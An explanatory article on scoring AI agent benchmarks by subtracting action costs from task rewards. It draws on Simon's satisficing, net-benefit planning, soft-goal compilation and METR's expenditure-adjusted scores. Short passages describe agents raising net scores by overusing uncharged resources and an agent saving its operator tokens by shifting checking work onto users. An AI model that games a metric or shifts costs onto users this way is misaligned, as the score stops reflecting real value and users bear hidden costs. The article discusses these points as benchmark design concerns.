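# Scoring good-enough and optimal solutions in agent benchmarks by subtracting action costs from task rewards

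## What satisficing and optimal mean when an agent is tested

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks for testing software that chooses its own actions, such as a language-model program that repairs code, books flights or operates a desktop computer. Most benchmarks report the share of tasks the agent completed, which leaves out the money, time or computing it used. One way to include these is to assign each action a cost and subtract the total from the task's reward. Two successes can then earn different scores, which raises an old question in decision theory about whether an agent should look for the optimal solution, the best one available, or accept one that meets a set standard. The economist Herbert Simon called the second approach satisficing.

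### The parts of a benchmark

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sets out a common vocabulary. A task is a test with defined inputs and criteria for success. Each attempt at it is a trial, and testers run several because a language model's output varies from run to run. The trajectory is the full record of a trial, including the tool calls, the intermediate results and any reasoning the agent wrote down. A grader is the logic that scores the trial. It may assess the trajectory or only the outcome, which is the final state of the agent's environment. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, for example, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The score is the task reward. It can be all or nothing, or it can include partial credit, such as for a support agent that identifies the customer's problem but never processes the refund.

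The designer also fixes what the agent can do. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) uses the example of a robot in an office with five locations. The robot can move one location clockwise or counterclockwise, get coffee, pick up mail, deliver either, or tidy the lab. A move works nine times in ten; otherwise the robot stays where it was. If the task is to bring the user a coffee, the robot can go round either way, collect the mail first, or do three laps of the building before it enters the coffee room. All of these end with coffee in the office, so they all belong to the solution space, the set of action sequences that would complete the task fully or in part. For most tasks that set is enormous, and most of the sequences in it include pointless actions.

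Benchmark designers foresee only some valid solutions. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 was marked as failing a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy, though its solution would have left the user better off. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks of web and desktop agents had marked as failures. In 16 (10.7%), the agent had done the task and the checker had rejected a valid result. The sample included no runs marked as passes, so it doesn't show how often checkers accept invalid results.

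Anthropic's advice is to grade what the agent produced and leave its path alone, since rigid checks on the path punish approaches that nobody thought of. That is sensible for deciding whether the task is done. But cost is a property of the path, and a grader that looks only at the product cannot see it. (The same guide does suggest logging turns, tokens and delays next to the grade.)

### Equal marks for unequal successes

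Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, show that agents with similar success rates can differ widely in token use and cost. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a benchmark of 89 tasks that agents carry out through a command line. Its ten leading agents have success rates so close that no difference between them is statistically significant. Six of the ten log their tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes and by which providers usually bill. Among those six, the median number of tokens per run varies 7.3-fold. For the four agents with list prices, the median run cost between $0.44 and $2.47. The agent with the lowest cost per run used the model with the highest price per token, so token prices alone would not have shown which agent cost least to run.

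Such gaps also appear when agents use the same model. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026), a study of agents that hunt for software vulnerabilities, ran several agents with DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the same ten tasks. Cybench and EnIGMA each solved five, but Cybench cost $49.34 in total and EnIGMA $21.06. A third agent, OpenCode, solved all ten for $8.58, so higher spending did not go with higher success. These totals include failed runs, and they do not show whether Cybench and EnIGMA solved the same five tasks. Part of the difference may come from how long each agent keeps going on a task it cannot do.

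A pass mark can hide differences in quality as well as cost. One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to speed up a slow database query. The test measures the new running time, compares it with a threshold, and then discards it. When Dong, Zhan and Hu changed the tests to print measurements like this, they found a task that three models passed every time, even though the median speed-up was 10.9-fold for one model and 1.3-fold for the other two.

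A solution is optimal if no other available solution does better under the stated score. If the score is pass or fail, every passing solution is optimal, including both the 44-cent run and the $2.47 run. Good enough and optimal differ only when successful solutions can receive different scores.

### Simon's good-enough solution

Traditional economics assumed that a rational person knows the available options, can work out the consequences of each, and ranks those consequences on a single scale. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon saw no evidence that people do this, or can do it, when a decision is complicated. He proposed a much simpler scale, on which an outcome is worth 1 if it is satisfactory and 0 if it is not. The person decides which outcomes are satisfactory, then looks for an action whose possible outcomes all are. If the options appear one at a time,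 the person takes the first that qualifies. The boundary between satisfactory and unsatisfactory outcomes is called the aspiration level.

Satisficing can greatly reduce the amount of search. Simon tried it on two middle-game chess positions. Sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal lines of play. By looking for a clearly winning move instead of the best one, he cut the number of lines to examine to fewer than 100.

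A pass/fail grader uses the same two-valued scale, and Simon had already considered the obvious objection to it. Someone selling a house might regard $15,000 as acceptable and anything above that as satisfactory. The scale then treats $16,000 and $25,000 alike, although any seller would prefer $25,000. Simon replied that the seller may never get to compare the two, because offers often arrive one at a time and the seller must accept or refuse $16,000 before knowing whether anyone will offer more. He added that if each further dollar brings less satisfaction than the last, a scale with a single step may be a fair approximation. The first reply doesn't justify pass/fail grading in a benchmark, because whoever scores the runs can compare them all at once. The second would justify it only if a fivefold difference in cost hardly mattered to the person paying.

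Aspiration levels rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce, which in Simon's account is part of why a search normally finds an acceptable option. A chooser can also keep its standard and consider more options. Simon thought that more persistent choosers rely more on widening the search.

In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), Simon described two ways to satisfice: simplify the problem until its exact optimum is computable, or keep the problem realistic and look for a solution that is merely adequate. His example of the first is a company that faces fluctuating demand and wants to balance the cost of holding stock against the cost of constantly changing its output and workforce. Solving that problem in full was often beyond the computers of the time. Assuming that all the costs are quadratic makes the best decision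 rule linear, and the planner then needs only the expected sales, not the whole distribution of possible sales. The resulting decisions are optimal for the assumed costs but at best satisfactory for the actual company. Simon held that neither approach is better in general.

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) argues that an agent working in an open environment generally cannot compute the best course of action over all possible futures, so it has to generate one that looks adequate. It must also choose how much computation, money and human attention to use in deciding.

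In 1955, Simon considered putting pay-off and the cost of discovering options on one scale. If both could be measured in money, he wrote, a weighted sum of the two would rank every option, and one could speak of an optimal degree of persistence. He objected that the chooser does not generally know these costs or the weights. A benchmark designer can set both, though they may choose a bad weight.

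### Three uses of the word

In Simon's sense, satisficing is an agent's internal rule to stop searching once it finds a solution that meets the standard. The term describes a process, so two agents can return the same solution even if only one of them satisficed.

In automated planning, the field that builds programs to find sequences of actions leading to a goal, an optimal planner returns a plan and guarantees that no lower-cost plan exists. A satisficing planner returns a valid plan without that guarantee. ICAPS's *Sequential Satisficing track*, part of the 2008 planning competition, asked entrants for low-cost plans, with cost defined as the sum of the costs of the plan's actions. Entrants therefore had good reason to keep improving a valid plan until time ran out, which is nearly the opposite of stopping at the first acceptable one. Still, the planning sense of the word and Simon's have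 a common origin. Simon compared his rule to the feasibility test in linear programming, which checks whether a plan respects the given limits, not whether a better plan exists. A required minimum pay-off is then one more limit.

In the remaining use, a plan is good enough if its probability of success reaches a threshold. Boutilier and colleagues list several ways to judge their office robot: whether its actions guarantee the goal, whether they maximise some objective, or whether they reach the goal "with sufficient probability" while almost certainly avoiding disasters. The last of these sets such a threshold. Suppose a room is two moves away and each move works nine times in ten. A plan that allows exactly two attempts reaches the room with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Allowing a third attempt if one fails raises the probability to 0.972, and allowing a fourth raises it to 0.996. If the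 threshold is 0.95, the two-attempt plan falls short and the other two pass, but the threshold gives no reason to prefer either of them.

A related rule from economics, by Castagnoli and LiCalzi, ranks options by their probability of doing better than an uncertain benchmark. *Simon's bounded rationality* (Giarlotta and Petralia, 2024) includes it among models of satisficing. The rule goes further than a threshold, because a chooser who follows the ranking takes the option with the highest probability instead of stopping at one that is high enough.

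### What a trajectory leaves open

A trajectory records the solution and the steps that led to it, but not the rule that made the agent stop there. If the coffee robot satisfices by taking the first route it considers, it can still reach the optimum because that route happens to be the shortest. Another robot might optimise by computing the shortest route exactly, but on a map that still shows a door builders have since bricked up. It does worse because it has to turn back. Like Simon's company with the quadratic costs, it found the best answer to a problem slightly different from the one it faced.

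Economists ran into this difficulty long ago. In his Nobel lecture, Simon argued that facts offered as support for the theory that people maximise fit other theories as well. For example, people buy less when a price rises. Maximisers would do that, but so would people following many other rules, because a higher price changes what anyone can afford. Giarlotta and Petralia add that what counts as satisficing depends so heavily on context that it may be unclear which behaviour would refute the theory of satisficing.

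In a model by the economist Papi, a satisficer can behave exactly like an optimiser. The satisficer goes through a series of menus and stops at the first option that beats a reference point. If nothing beats it, the satisficer takes the best option found. When the reference point is high enough, the satisficer therefore inspects every menu and picks the best option available.

A tester who wants to know which rule an agent follows therefore has to vary the task. The tester could put an adequate solution where the agent will meet it early and one with a much lower action cost further on, then swap them and repeat over many trials. An agent that keeps taking whichever comes first is probably satisficing. The trajectory of a language-model agent often includes written reasoning too, and a remark there that an answer is good enough is some evidence of satisficing, though it seems weaker than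 evidence from the swap because the remark may not reflect why the agent stopped.

For scoring, none of this needs settling. A score can apply to the solution and its cost whatever rule lay behind them.

### Six runs of one task

An agent might be asked to find out which of a company's suppliers raised their prices last year and by how much. The task reward is 100 for full success and 60 for a partial answer, which gives the names without the amounts. Each action has a cost in abstract units, and the total cost of a run is the sum over its actions. Six runs went as follows.

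| Run | What happened | Task reward | Total action cost |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| A | Full success | 100 | 10 |
| B | Full success | 100 | 25 |
| C | Full success | 100 | 70 |
| D | Partial answer | 60 | 4 |
| E | Failure | 0 | 30 |
| F | No action taken | 0 | 0 |

A pass/fail grader that requires full success gives A, B and C the same mark, although C's action cost was seven times A's. It also gives D, E and F zero. Partial credit raises D's score but still gives E and F the same score, even though E incurred an action cost of 30 units to end up where F already was.

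An agent with an aspiration level of 60 would stop at D's answer, having spent 4. An agent with a level of 100 would reject that answer and carry on, unable to know when it decides whether this will lead to something like A or something like C or E.

A is the lowest-cost full success among the six runs, but that does not establish that it is optimal. The solution space may well contain a full success with a cost of 7 that no run found.

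## Subtracting action costs from the task reward

The six supplier runs differ both in what they achieved and in what they cost. The net score combines the two:

U = R − λ·Σc(a)

R is the task reward, c(a) is the cost of action a, and Σ sums over all the actions in the trajectory. The cost scale λ is the number of reward points subtracted per unit of cost. Choosing λ is a separate problem, so this example sets it to 1.

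An agent's regret is the optimal net score minus its own. Nobody knows the optimal net score for the supplier task, so the last column below uses the net score of run A, the best of the six runs, instead.

| Run | Task reward | Total action cost | Net score | Regret against A |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A: full success | 100 | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| B: full success | 100 | 25 | 75 | 15 |
| C: full success | 100 | 70 | 30 | 60 |
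| D: partial answer | 60 | 4 | 56 | 34 |
| E: failure | 0 | 30 | −30 | 120 |
| F: no action | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |

If a full success is possible at an action cost of only 7, the optimal net score is 93 and every regret in the table goes up by 3. The gaps between the runs stay the same, so a tester can rank the runs without knowing the optimum but can't tell how much room for improvement is left. *DetourBench* (2026) avoids this problem by restricting its test environments enough that an exhaustive search can find the fewest actions needed to complete each task.

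Research on choosing between language models uses the same subtraction. *Neural Bandit Based Optimal LLM Selection for a Pipeline of Subtasks* (2025) defines "net reward" as accuracy minus a weighted monetary cost. It adds up the regret over a series of choices, so a method that learns slowly which model to use ends with a larger total.

A, B and C all succeeded in full, so their scores differ only because of their action costs. B's action costs were 15 units higher than A's, so its score is 15 lower.

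D's result is more surprising, because its partial answer beats C's full one by 26 points. C earned 40 points more than D, but its actions cost 66 units more. This ranking is fair only if the missing price rises are worth about 40 points. If the company can do nothing with the suppliers' names alone, the designer gave D too much credit. With no partial credit, D would score −4.

Partial credit can change results a great deal. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on command-line tasks with a three-hour limit. Thirty of the tasks require the agent to reproduce the behaviour of a scientific or engineering program from examples. The average reward on these tasks was 0.221 with pass/fail grading and 0.653 with partial credit, so subtracting the same costs from both would give very different net scores.

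### Negative scores and when to quit

E and F both failed, but F scores 30 points more because it took no actions. Any agent can score zero by doing nothing, if the task allows it and inaction does no harm. A negative score therefore means that, in hindsight, the user would have been better off not running the agent.

An agent can make a good decision and still get a negative score. Suppose a task has a reward of 100, and an attempt has an action cost of 30 and succeeds half the time. The average score is 0.5 × 100 − 30 = 20, so the agent should try, even though half of its runs will score −30.

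At any point in a run, whether an agent should continue depends on its chance of success from there and the cost still to come, not on what it has already spent. For example, suppose an agent has spent 20 units and has a one-in-four chance of earning the 100-point reward if it spends another 30. Continuing would earn 25 points on average and cost 30, bringing its expected score to −25. Stopping would leave it at −20, so it should stop.

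Language-model agents often use more tokens or take longer when they fail than when they succeed. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compared seven agent programs, running five language models, on one software task. The median failed run used 181,806 input tokens, compared with 81,510 for the median completed run. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that the failed runs of two coding agents were between 12.6% and 82.5% longer than their successful ones, and suggested stopping attempts early when they are likely to fail.

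The length of a run alone is a poor reason to quit, though. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) also found that every agent it examined took more steps when it failed, but agents tend to fail on hard tasks, which take longer whatever the outcome. When the paper compared different agents on the same task, the successful ones took about 10% more steps.

Results from Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 support the same conclusion. Li and colleagues found that 42% of successes came after the first hour. The median successful run took 24 minutes for GPT-6-astra and 141 minutes for DeepSeek V4 Pro. If agents had to give up after an hour, GPT-6-astra would lose almost none of its successes, while DeepSeek would lose most of them. A good quitting rule therefore has to account for the agent's own chances of success, and an agent that judges them well will get a better net score.

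An agent that succeeds one time in five, at an average cost of 30, has an average net score of −10, so it ranks below a program that does nothing and scores 0. This ranking is correct if λ is right, because running the agent leaves the user worse off, but if λ is too high, the benchmark has ranked a useful agent below a useless one. Listing the do-nothing program among the results would show readers where zero falls.

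### Net benefit in automated planning

Automated planning has used this kind of score for more than twenty years. In classical planning, a plan has to achieve every goal. *Effective Approaches for Partial Satisfaction (Over-Subscription) Planning* (van den Briel, Nigenda and colleagues, 2004) studied agents without the resources to do that, and the name "net benefit" goes back to this paper. Each goal has a value, each action has a cost, and the best plan maximizes the total value of the goals it achieves minus the total cost of its actions. The paper tested three planners, one based on integer programming and two that search with rules of thumb. The rule-of-thumb planners found plans of comparable quality with a small fraction of the computation.

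*Anytime Heuristic Search for Partial Satisfaction Planning* (Benton, Do and Kambhampati, 2008) gives the example of a truck that starts at location A with three packages. A delivery to B is worth 50, to C 100, to D 300 and to E 100. The truck can make only three of these deliveries, and the best plan skips B, which is worth the least, and drives from A to C, then to D, then to E. The deliveries are worth 500 and the driving costs 90 + 200 + 50 = 340, so the net benefit is 160. The last leg is worth including because it costs 50 and earns 100.

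Since every goal is optional, any sequence of actions the truck can carry out is a valid plan, including the empty one. Benton and colleagues' planner starts with the empty plan and replaces its current plan whenever it finds a better one. In a benchmark with partial credit, a tester can likewise calculate a net score at any point in a run.

The International Planning Competition (2008) had a separate track for net benefit. Planners had 30 minutes for each of 180 problems, which were divided into groups of 30, and a single suboptimal plan reduced the score for its group to zero. Gamer won with 71 problems solved, ahead of Mips-XXL with 55 and a planner from the HSP family with 49. The organisers had also planned a satisficing version, but cancelled it for lack of entrants. The scores took into account the cost of a plan's actions but not the time spent finding the plan.

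### Turning optional goals into ordinary costs

A net-benefit planner seems to face the linked problems of choosing which goals to pursue and finding a way to achieve them at low cost. Several research groups wrote special search methods for this. Keyder and Geffner (2009), in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*, proved that no special method is necessary by showing how to rewrite any problem with optional goals as one in which every goal is compulsory and the planner only has to minimise cost.

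The supplier task can serve as an example, with the names worth 60 and the price rises worth 40. The rewriting goes as follows:

1. For each optional goal, add a compulsory bookkeeping goal. The supplier task gets two, "names settled" and "price rises settled".
2. Add a free action called *end*. Once the agent takes it, no ordinary actions are possible.
3. Add two ways to settle each goal after *end*. *Collect* is free, but the agent can use it only if it has achieved the goal. *Forgo* is for goals it hasn't achieved, and costs exactly what the goal was worth.

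Run A still costs 10, because it can collect both goals at no extra cost. Run D costs 4 for its actions and 40 for forgoing the price rises, for a total of 44. Run F, which did nothing, costs 100, and run E costs 130. Each new cost equals 100 minus the run's net score at λ = 1.

The general proof is short. Let V be the value of all the goals together. A plan that earns R misses goals worth V − R, so its new cost is

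Σc(a) + (V − R) = V − (R − Σc(a)) = V − U

V is the same for every plan, so the plan with the lowest new cost has the highest net score in the original problem, and the other plans keep their order too. The rewriting also shows that a designer who subtracts action costs from rewards accepts treating a missed goal as another cost, equal to that goal's reward.

Keyder and Geffner then gave rewritten versions of the competition's problems to ordinary cost-minimising planners. One from the HSP family solved 78, while Gamer had solved 71 of the originals. Much of the gain came from replacing the crude method used by the HSP entry in the net-benefit track, which found an optimal plan for roughly every possible subset of the goals (ten goals have 1,024 subsets). Mips-XXL solved 50 of the rewritten problems, compared with 55 of the originals.

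The gap was larger among planners that don't guarantee an optimum. Given the rewritten problems, LAMA found the best plan or tied for it on 97 of 110 (the figure in the paper's table; its text gives 98). The best planner on the original problems did so on 34.

Benton and colleagues reported the opposite result. Their planner did better on problems with explicit optional goals than a version of it did on the rewritten problems. Keyder and Geffner blamed that version's uninformative cost estimates, which led it to forgo every goal. It also lacked a fixed order for settling the goals, and ten goals have about 3.6 million possible orders, all equally costly. So the proof guarantees that the two forms have the same best plans, but not that a given planner will solve both forms equally easily.

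*Cost-Optimal and Net-Benefit Planning*, a later complexity analysis, shows that finding the lowest-cost plan is no harder than finding the shortest when all costs are positive whole numbers, but becomes substantially harder when some actions have zero cost. *End* and *collect* both have zero cost, so the rewriting produces a problem of the harder kind. This matters for computing the optimal plan for comparison, but not for scoring a finished run, which takes only addition and subtraction.

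### Reward that arrives along the way

In the supplier task, the agent receives its reward once, at the end. Boutilier and colleagues use a more general form, in which an agent can collect reward in every state it passes through and incurs a cost for each action. The value of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards minus the sum of the costs.

Their office robot earns 10 points in any state where no mail is waiting and it isn't carrying any. It begins in the mailroom with no mail and earns 10. It stays put, and mail arrives. It then picks up the mail, moves twice, and hands the mail to the user, returning to a state worth 10. The total is 20 before subtracting action costs. Subtracting 1 for every action except staying put removes 4 points, for one pickup, two moves and one delivery, which leaves 16.

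The charge lowers the total, but the robot should still deliver the mail. If it had ignored the mail, it would have ended this stretch with 10 points, so delivering still gains it 6. At a charge of 2.5 per action, delivering gains nothing, and at any higher charge the robot would score more over this stretch by leaving the mail where it is.

### Letting the agent spend its best amount

All the scores so far take the agent's spending as it happened. *Metrics of Agent Ability*, a survey by Tom Cunningham that the AI evaluation organisation METR put out in July 2026, describes a measure that lets spending vary. It starts from a curve s(x), the score an agent reaches when it spends x, and a function U(s, x) that gives the value of a score s obtained at expenditure x. The expenditure-adjusted score ŝ is then the solution of

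U(ŝ, 0) = max U(s(x), x), over all x ≥ 0

Getting a score of ŝ for free would be just as good as using the agent at its best level of spending. With plain subtraction, U(s, x) = s − λx, and the formula reduces to ŝ = max (s(x) − λx).

Suppose an agent reaches 40 points after spending 5, 70 after 15, 85 after 35 and 90 after 80. At λ = 1, subtracting the spending from the points gives 35, 55, 50 and 10. The agent's expenditure-adjusted score is the highest of these, 55, which it reaches after spending 15.

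The formula assumes that somebody stops the agent at the right moment. If this agent always continues until it has spent 80, its actual runs have a net score of 10, but its expenditure-adjusted score is still 55. The adjusted score suits a user who will set the budget. If the agent decides when to stop, the average net score of its actual runs is more informative, because it falls when the agent stops too early or too late.

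The curve is also hard to measure. An agent with a week may choose a different approach from one with a day, so scores taken partway through a long run may not match those from separate short runs. METR recommends telling agents both their budget and the scoring rule. That seems right for net scores generally, because an agent that doesn't know what its actions cost can hardly economise on them.

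METR also wants x to include every cost, not just the price of running the model. In *Expenditure Horizon*, METR (2026) tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Computing time for experiments made up around 70–90% of the cost of most runs, so a score that subtracted only the cost of the agent's tokens would have left out most of the spending.

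### Whether reward and cost share a unit

Subtracting cost from reward makes sense only if the two have a common unit, and some researchers prefer not to assume one. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* keeps completion and cost separate because they measure different things. It computes its main cost figures only from runs that finished the job, partly because a failed run delivers nothing, so its cost per unit of delivered work is unbounded.

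That is a good argument against dividing cost by work done, but not against subtraction, where E scores −30. Looking only at completed runs also has a drawback, since it can hide the high costs of an agent's failed runs. The study avoids this by reporting the cost of failure separately.

*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) addresses the unit problem by pricing every term in dollars. The reward for a query is minus the sum of its dollar cost, a charge for delay, a charge for an error and, where the system may decline to answer, a charge for declining. Failure becomes an expense, as in Keyder and Geffner's rewriting. The prices will differ between users, because a hospital has more to lose from a wrong answer than a film-recommendation site. But people already put a minimum price on failure, even if they never calculate it, when they pay $2 a run for an agent instead of 50 cents for one that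 fails more often.

Task rewards can sometimes be measured by the cost of human labour. METR used interviews with two prolific contributors and a language model's estimates of past work to estimate that each further 1% improvement in the NanoGPT speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. An agent's value is then what its improvement would have cost in human labour, minus what the agent cost. An agent that achieved a 2% improvement for $3,000 would have saved about $2,000. METR considers the labour estimate highly uncertain, and the method only works for tasks where someone knows what the human labour would cost.

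A cruder solution is to rescale both quantities to run from 0 to 1. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) does this for models that play strategic games, with the formula

g = (v + λ(1 − c)) / (1 + λ)

where v is the rescaled result of the game, c the rescaled cost, and λ is 1. For a fixed set of models this gives the same ranking as v − λc. However, zero no longer marks the point where the user might as well not have bothered: a model that achieves nothing at the lowest cost scores 0.5. The rescaling of cost also depends on the lowest and highest token prices among the models compared. If the tester adds a more expensive model, the cost differences among the others shrink, and their order can change even though none of them has behaved differently.

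Putting costs in a common unit doesn't show who bears them. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, treats the cost of running an agent and the cost of its actions as separate dimensions, partly because different people may bear them. An agent can save its operator tokens by leaving the user more to check, which raises the net score if the user's time isn't subtracted.

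### Whether costs add up

The formula also assumes that the total cost is the sum of separate charges, which Boutilier and colleagues call restrictive. In their example, a user might want the lab tidy as soon as possible after nine o'clock, or might insist that mail never wait more than ten minutes. A fixed charge per action can't capture the difference between waiting nine minutes and waiting eleven.

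They answer that one can add the missing information to the state description, such as the clock time or how long the mail has been waiting. The action costs are then additive again, but there are many more states. This is mainly a problem for a planner, which has to search through them. A benchmark scores finished runs, so the scorer can look up how long the mail waited if the log has timestamps.

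If an agent runs two 30-second searches in parallel, they take 30 seconds in total, but a penalty for the elapsed time of each search would count 60. Basing the penalty on the length of the whole run avoids this double counting.

The same action can also cost different amounts in different situations. Speck (2022) notes in *Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions* that classical planners usually work with constant action costs, which can require an exponentially larger description of the problem. A scorer can avoid this by taking the actual charge from the bill.

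Rewards may not be additive either. In the supplier task, a list of price rises without names would be worthless, so it should not earn 40 points. Keyder and Geffner extend their method to such cases by assigning value to combinations of conditions. A designer could give 60 points for the names and another 40 for having both names and price rises. The extension also handles penalties, such as a 10-point deduction if two conditions both hold at the end.

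### Whether every unit matters equally

With a constant λ, every unit of cost subtracts the same number of points, and a gain of five percentage points in reliability is worth the same anywhere on the scale. METR points out that going from 95% to 100% can be far more valuable than going from 40% to 45%. Suppose one payroll agent succeeds 95% of the time at a cost of 10 and another always succeeds at a cost of 20. With 100 points per success and λ = 1, their net scores are 85 and 80. Many companies would still choose the second agent because it always pays people correctly.

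One remedy is to change the reward and keep the subtraction. METR suggests counting the "nines" of reliability, so that 90% counts as 1, 99% as 2 and 99.9% as 3. But perfect reliability then becomes infinitely valuable, and no finite cost could outweigh it. The more flexible general function U(s, x) can penalize each further dollar more heavily as the budget runs out, or give no value to anything that arrives after a deadline, but the designer then has to choose and defend a whole curve instead of one number.

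A practical advantage of constant rates is that readers can calculate the average net score over many runs from just two averages, by subtracting λ times the average cost from the average reward. With a curve, they would need data from the individual runs.

### Different mixes behind one score

If each success earns 100 points and λ = 1, a run that does nothing and a full success that costs 100 both have a net score of zero. Average scores across a benchmark can also match for very different agents. If agent X completes 60% of its tasks at an average cost of 5, and agent Y completes 90% at an average cost of 35, both have an average net score of 55. X suits someone who has many small jobs and can tolerate failures, while Y is better for someone who needs the work done.

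Some comparisons have the same winner at any positive λ. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, ran Gemini 3.8 Flash with low and medium reasoning on the OSWorld benchmark. Both settings scored 91.6%, but medium took 250 seconds per task, compared with 127 for low, and cost about twice as much, so low wins however little weight the user puts on cost. But cua-speedrun found that the best agent generally depends on the benchmark and on the performance a user needs within a given time or budget. It reports score, time and cost side by side.

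The survey of cost and utility likewise recommends reporting the raw measures before combining them. For X and Y, that means reporting their success rates and average costs alongside their combined scores of 55. Readers can then apply their own weight to cost. Halving the weight gives 57.5 for X and 72.5 for Y, and doubling it gives 50 for X and 20 for Y.

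## What to charge for and how much

Before any agent runs, the designer of a net score has to decide which resources count as costs and how many reward points to subtract for each unit used. Either decision can change which agent scores highest.

### The resources an agent uses up

Steps are the easiest thing to charge for, because they are simple to count and the count doesn't depend on the computer's speed. Robot-navigation benchmarks use path length for similar reasons. But some steps can take much longer than others. Zhang (2026), in *MyAG*, timed the actions of a web-browsing agent. On average, a scroll took 1.00 seconds, typing 2.55, a click 3.66 and a deliberate wait 7.82. Scrolls made up 29% of the actions but only 11% of the time spent on them. With a uniform charge per step, the charge for eight scrolls would be eight times the charge for one wait, although they take about as long.

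Timing the browser isn't enough either. In Zhang's simplest set-up, where the agent picks one action at a time and never backtracks, the browser accounted for 13.8% of the running time and calls to the language model for about 85%. Zhang therefore records a model cost and an environment cost for each run:

model cost = Σ(α · input tokens + β · output tokens)

environment cost = Σw(s, a)

Here w(s, a) is the cost of taking action a in state s. The designer can use the weights α and β to price input tokens differently from output tokens, as most providers do. Zhang warns that suitable weights depend on the provider and the hardware.

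Tokens and tool calls can be added together if both are priced in money. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) do this for agents that answer questions by searching the web. The cost of a question is the token bill plus, for each tool, the number of calls times the price per call. Cached input, which is text the model has already processed in an earlier round, has a lower token rate. Token and tool costs tend to rise together because the agent has to read whatever a search returns.

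As on Terminal-Bench, list prices can be a poor guide to what a run will cost. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* compared eight reasoning models on nine tasks. In 21.8% of the pairings, the model with the lower list price cost more in total, by a factor of up to 28, because models differ so much in how many tokens they use to reason. Those tokens can be awkward to count. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* needed consistency checks to decide how to extract the number of reasoning tokens, and used completion tokens, which cover the model's whole output, as its main measure of effort. A designer who charges in dollars can avoid some of these problems by using the actual bill.

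Some costs don't appear on the model provider's bill. Delay matters to whoever is waiting, and experiments can cost more than tokens, as in METR's NanoGPT tests. For a robot, energy may matter more than money. *Choosing Objectives in Over-Subscription Planning* (Smith, 2004) describes a Mars rover with an instrument that needs a lot of energy to warm up but little to stay warm. The second measurement then uses far less energy than the first, so a fixed charge per measurement would not fit both.

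A designer who charges for several resources must avoid overlapping charges. The price of a token already covers the provider's electricity, so a separate energy charge counts that electricity twice, unless the charge is for something the price leaves out, such as emissions.

The choice of which resource to charge for can alone determine which agent scores higher. *When Does Less Information Pay?* (Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues, 2026) compared simple agents under four tariffs, each charging for a different resource. The agents' world has four equally likely states, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and in one task the agent must name the left-hand digit. An agent that sorts the states into {00, 01} and {10, 11} is always right. An agent that can only tell 11 from the other three is right 75% of the time. Both use two categories, so a charge per category never changes their order. But the accurate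 agent retains 1 bit of information about the state, while the other retains 0.81. If each correct answer earns 1 point, the less accurate agent scores higher when the charge per bit exceeds about 1.3 points.

### Resources that cost nothing

If a benchmark deducts points for using one resource but not another, an agent can raise its score by using more of the second. Suppose the supplier task deducts 1 point per database search but none for tokens. Two agents find the full answer, worth 100 points. Agent P uses 10 searches and 20,000 tokens of reasoning, while agent Q uses 6 searches and 400,000 tokens. P scores 90 and Q scores 94. If the task also deducted 0.1 points per 1,000 tokens, P would score 88 and Q would score 54.

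Whether Q wasted those tokens depends on what the benchmark is for. Long deliberation is worthwhile when actions are slow or irreversible. The game benchmark ARC-AGI-3 deliberately counts moves in the game and not the reasoning between them. A high score therefore shows that the agent needed few moves, though readers may well mistake it for evidence that the agent was cheap to run.

The same thing happens in automated planning. Speck describes a rover that carries a drone with a small battery. Only the drone's actions have a cost, so a planner can make the rover drive any distance to shorten a flight. This is harmless as long as the real cost of driving is close to zero.

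Liu and colleagues make a reasonable compromise by limiting only the number of tool calls but including both calls and tokens in the cost. They chose this limit partly because calls determine how much outside information an agent can get, and partly because nobody can predict how many tokens a task with many steps will need. An agent that stays within its call limit by reasoning at great length is still charged for the reasoning.

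### Telling the agent what things cost

An agent that hasn't seen the prices may guess that a web search costs little and a day of computing costs a lot, but it can't guess arbitrary prices, such as the randomised tool prices in the benchmark CostBench.

Suppose a benchmark deducts 20 points for each search and the instructions don't mention it. The agent will search as thoroughly as it usually does and get a very low score, and we can't tell from that whether it could have searched less. The score then measures how well the agent's habits happen to suit the action costs the designer chose. That can be worth knowing, since most users never tell an agent how much each click matters to them. If the agent does know the action costs, the score measures its ability to economise as well as its ability to do the task. A benchmark should state which of these it tests, and could easily test both by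 running each task with and without the action costs in the instructions.

Liu and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind, but told agents about limits rather than prices. Their Budget Tracker adds a note after each tool response with the number of calls used and the number left. They tested it with three models on three sets of search questions, allowing 100 calls per tool. Accuracy rose in all nine combinations, by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points, but several gains are no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

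The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web-search questions, include the costs:

| Budget Tracker | Calls allowed per tool | Accuracy | Cost per question |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No | 10 | 10.3% | 5.2¢ |
| No | 30 | 10.5% | 8.0¢ |
| No | 100 | 12.6% | 9.9¢ |
| Yes | 10 | 12.8% | 6.8¢ |

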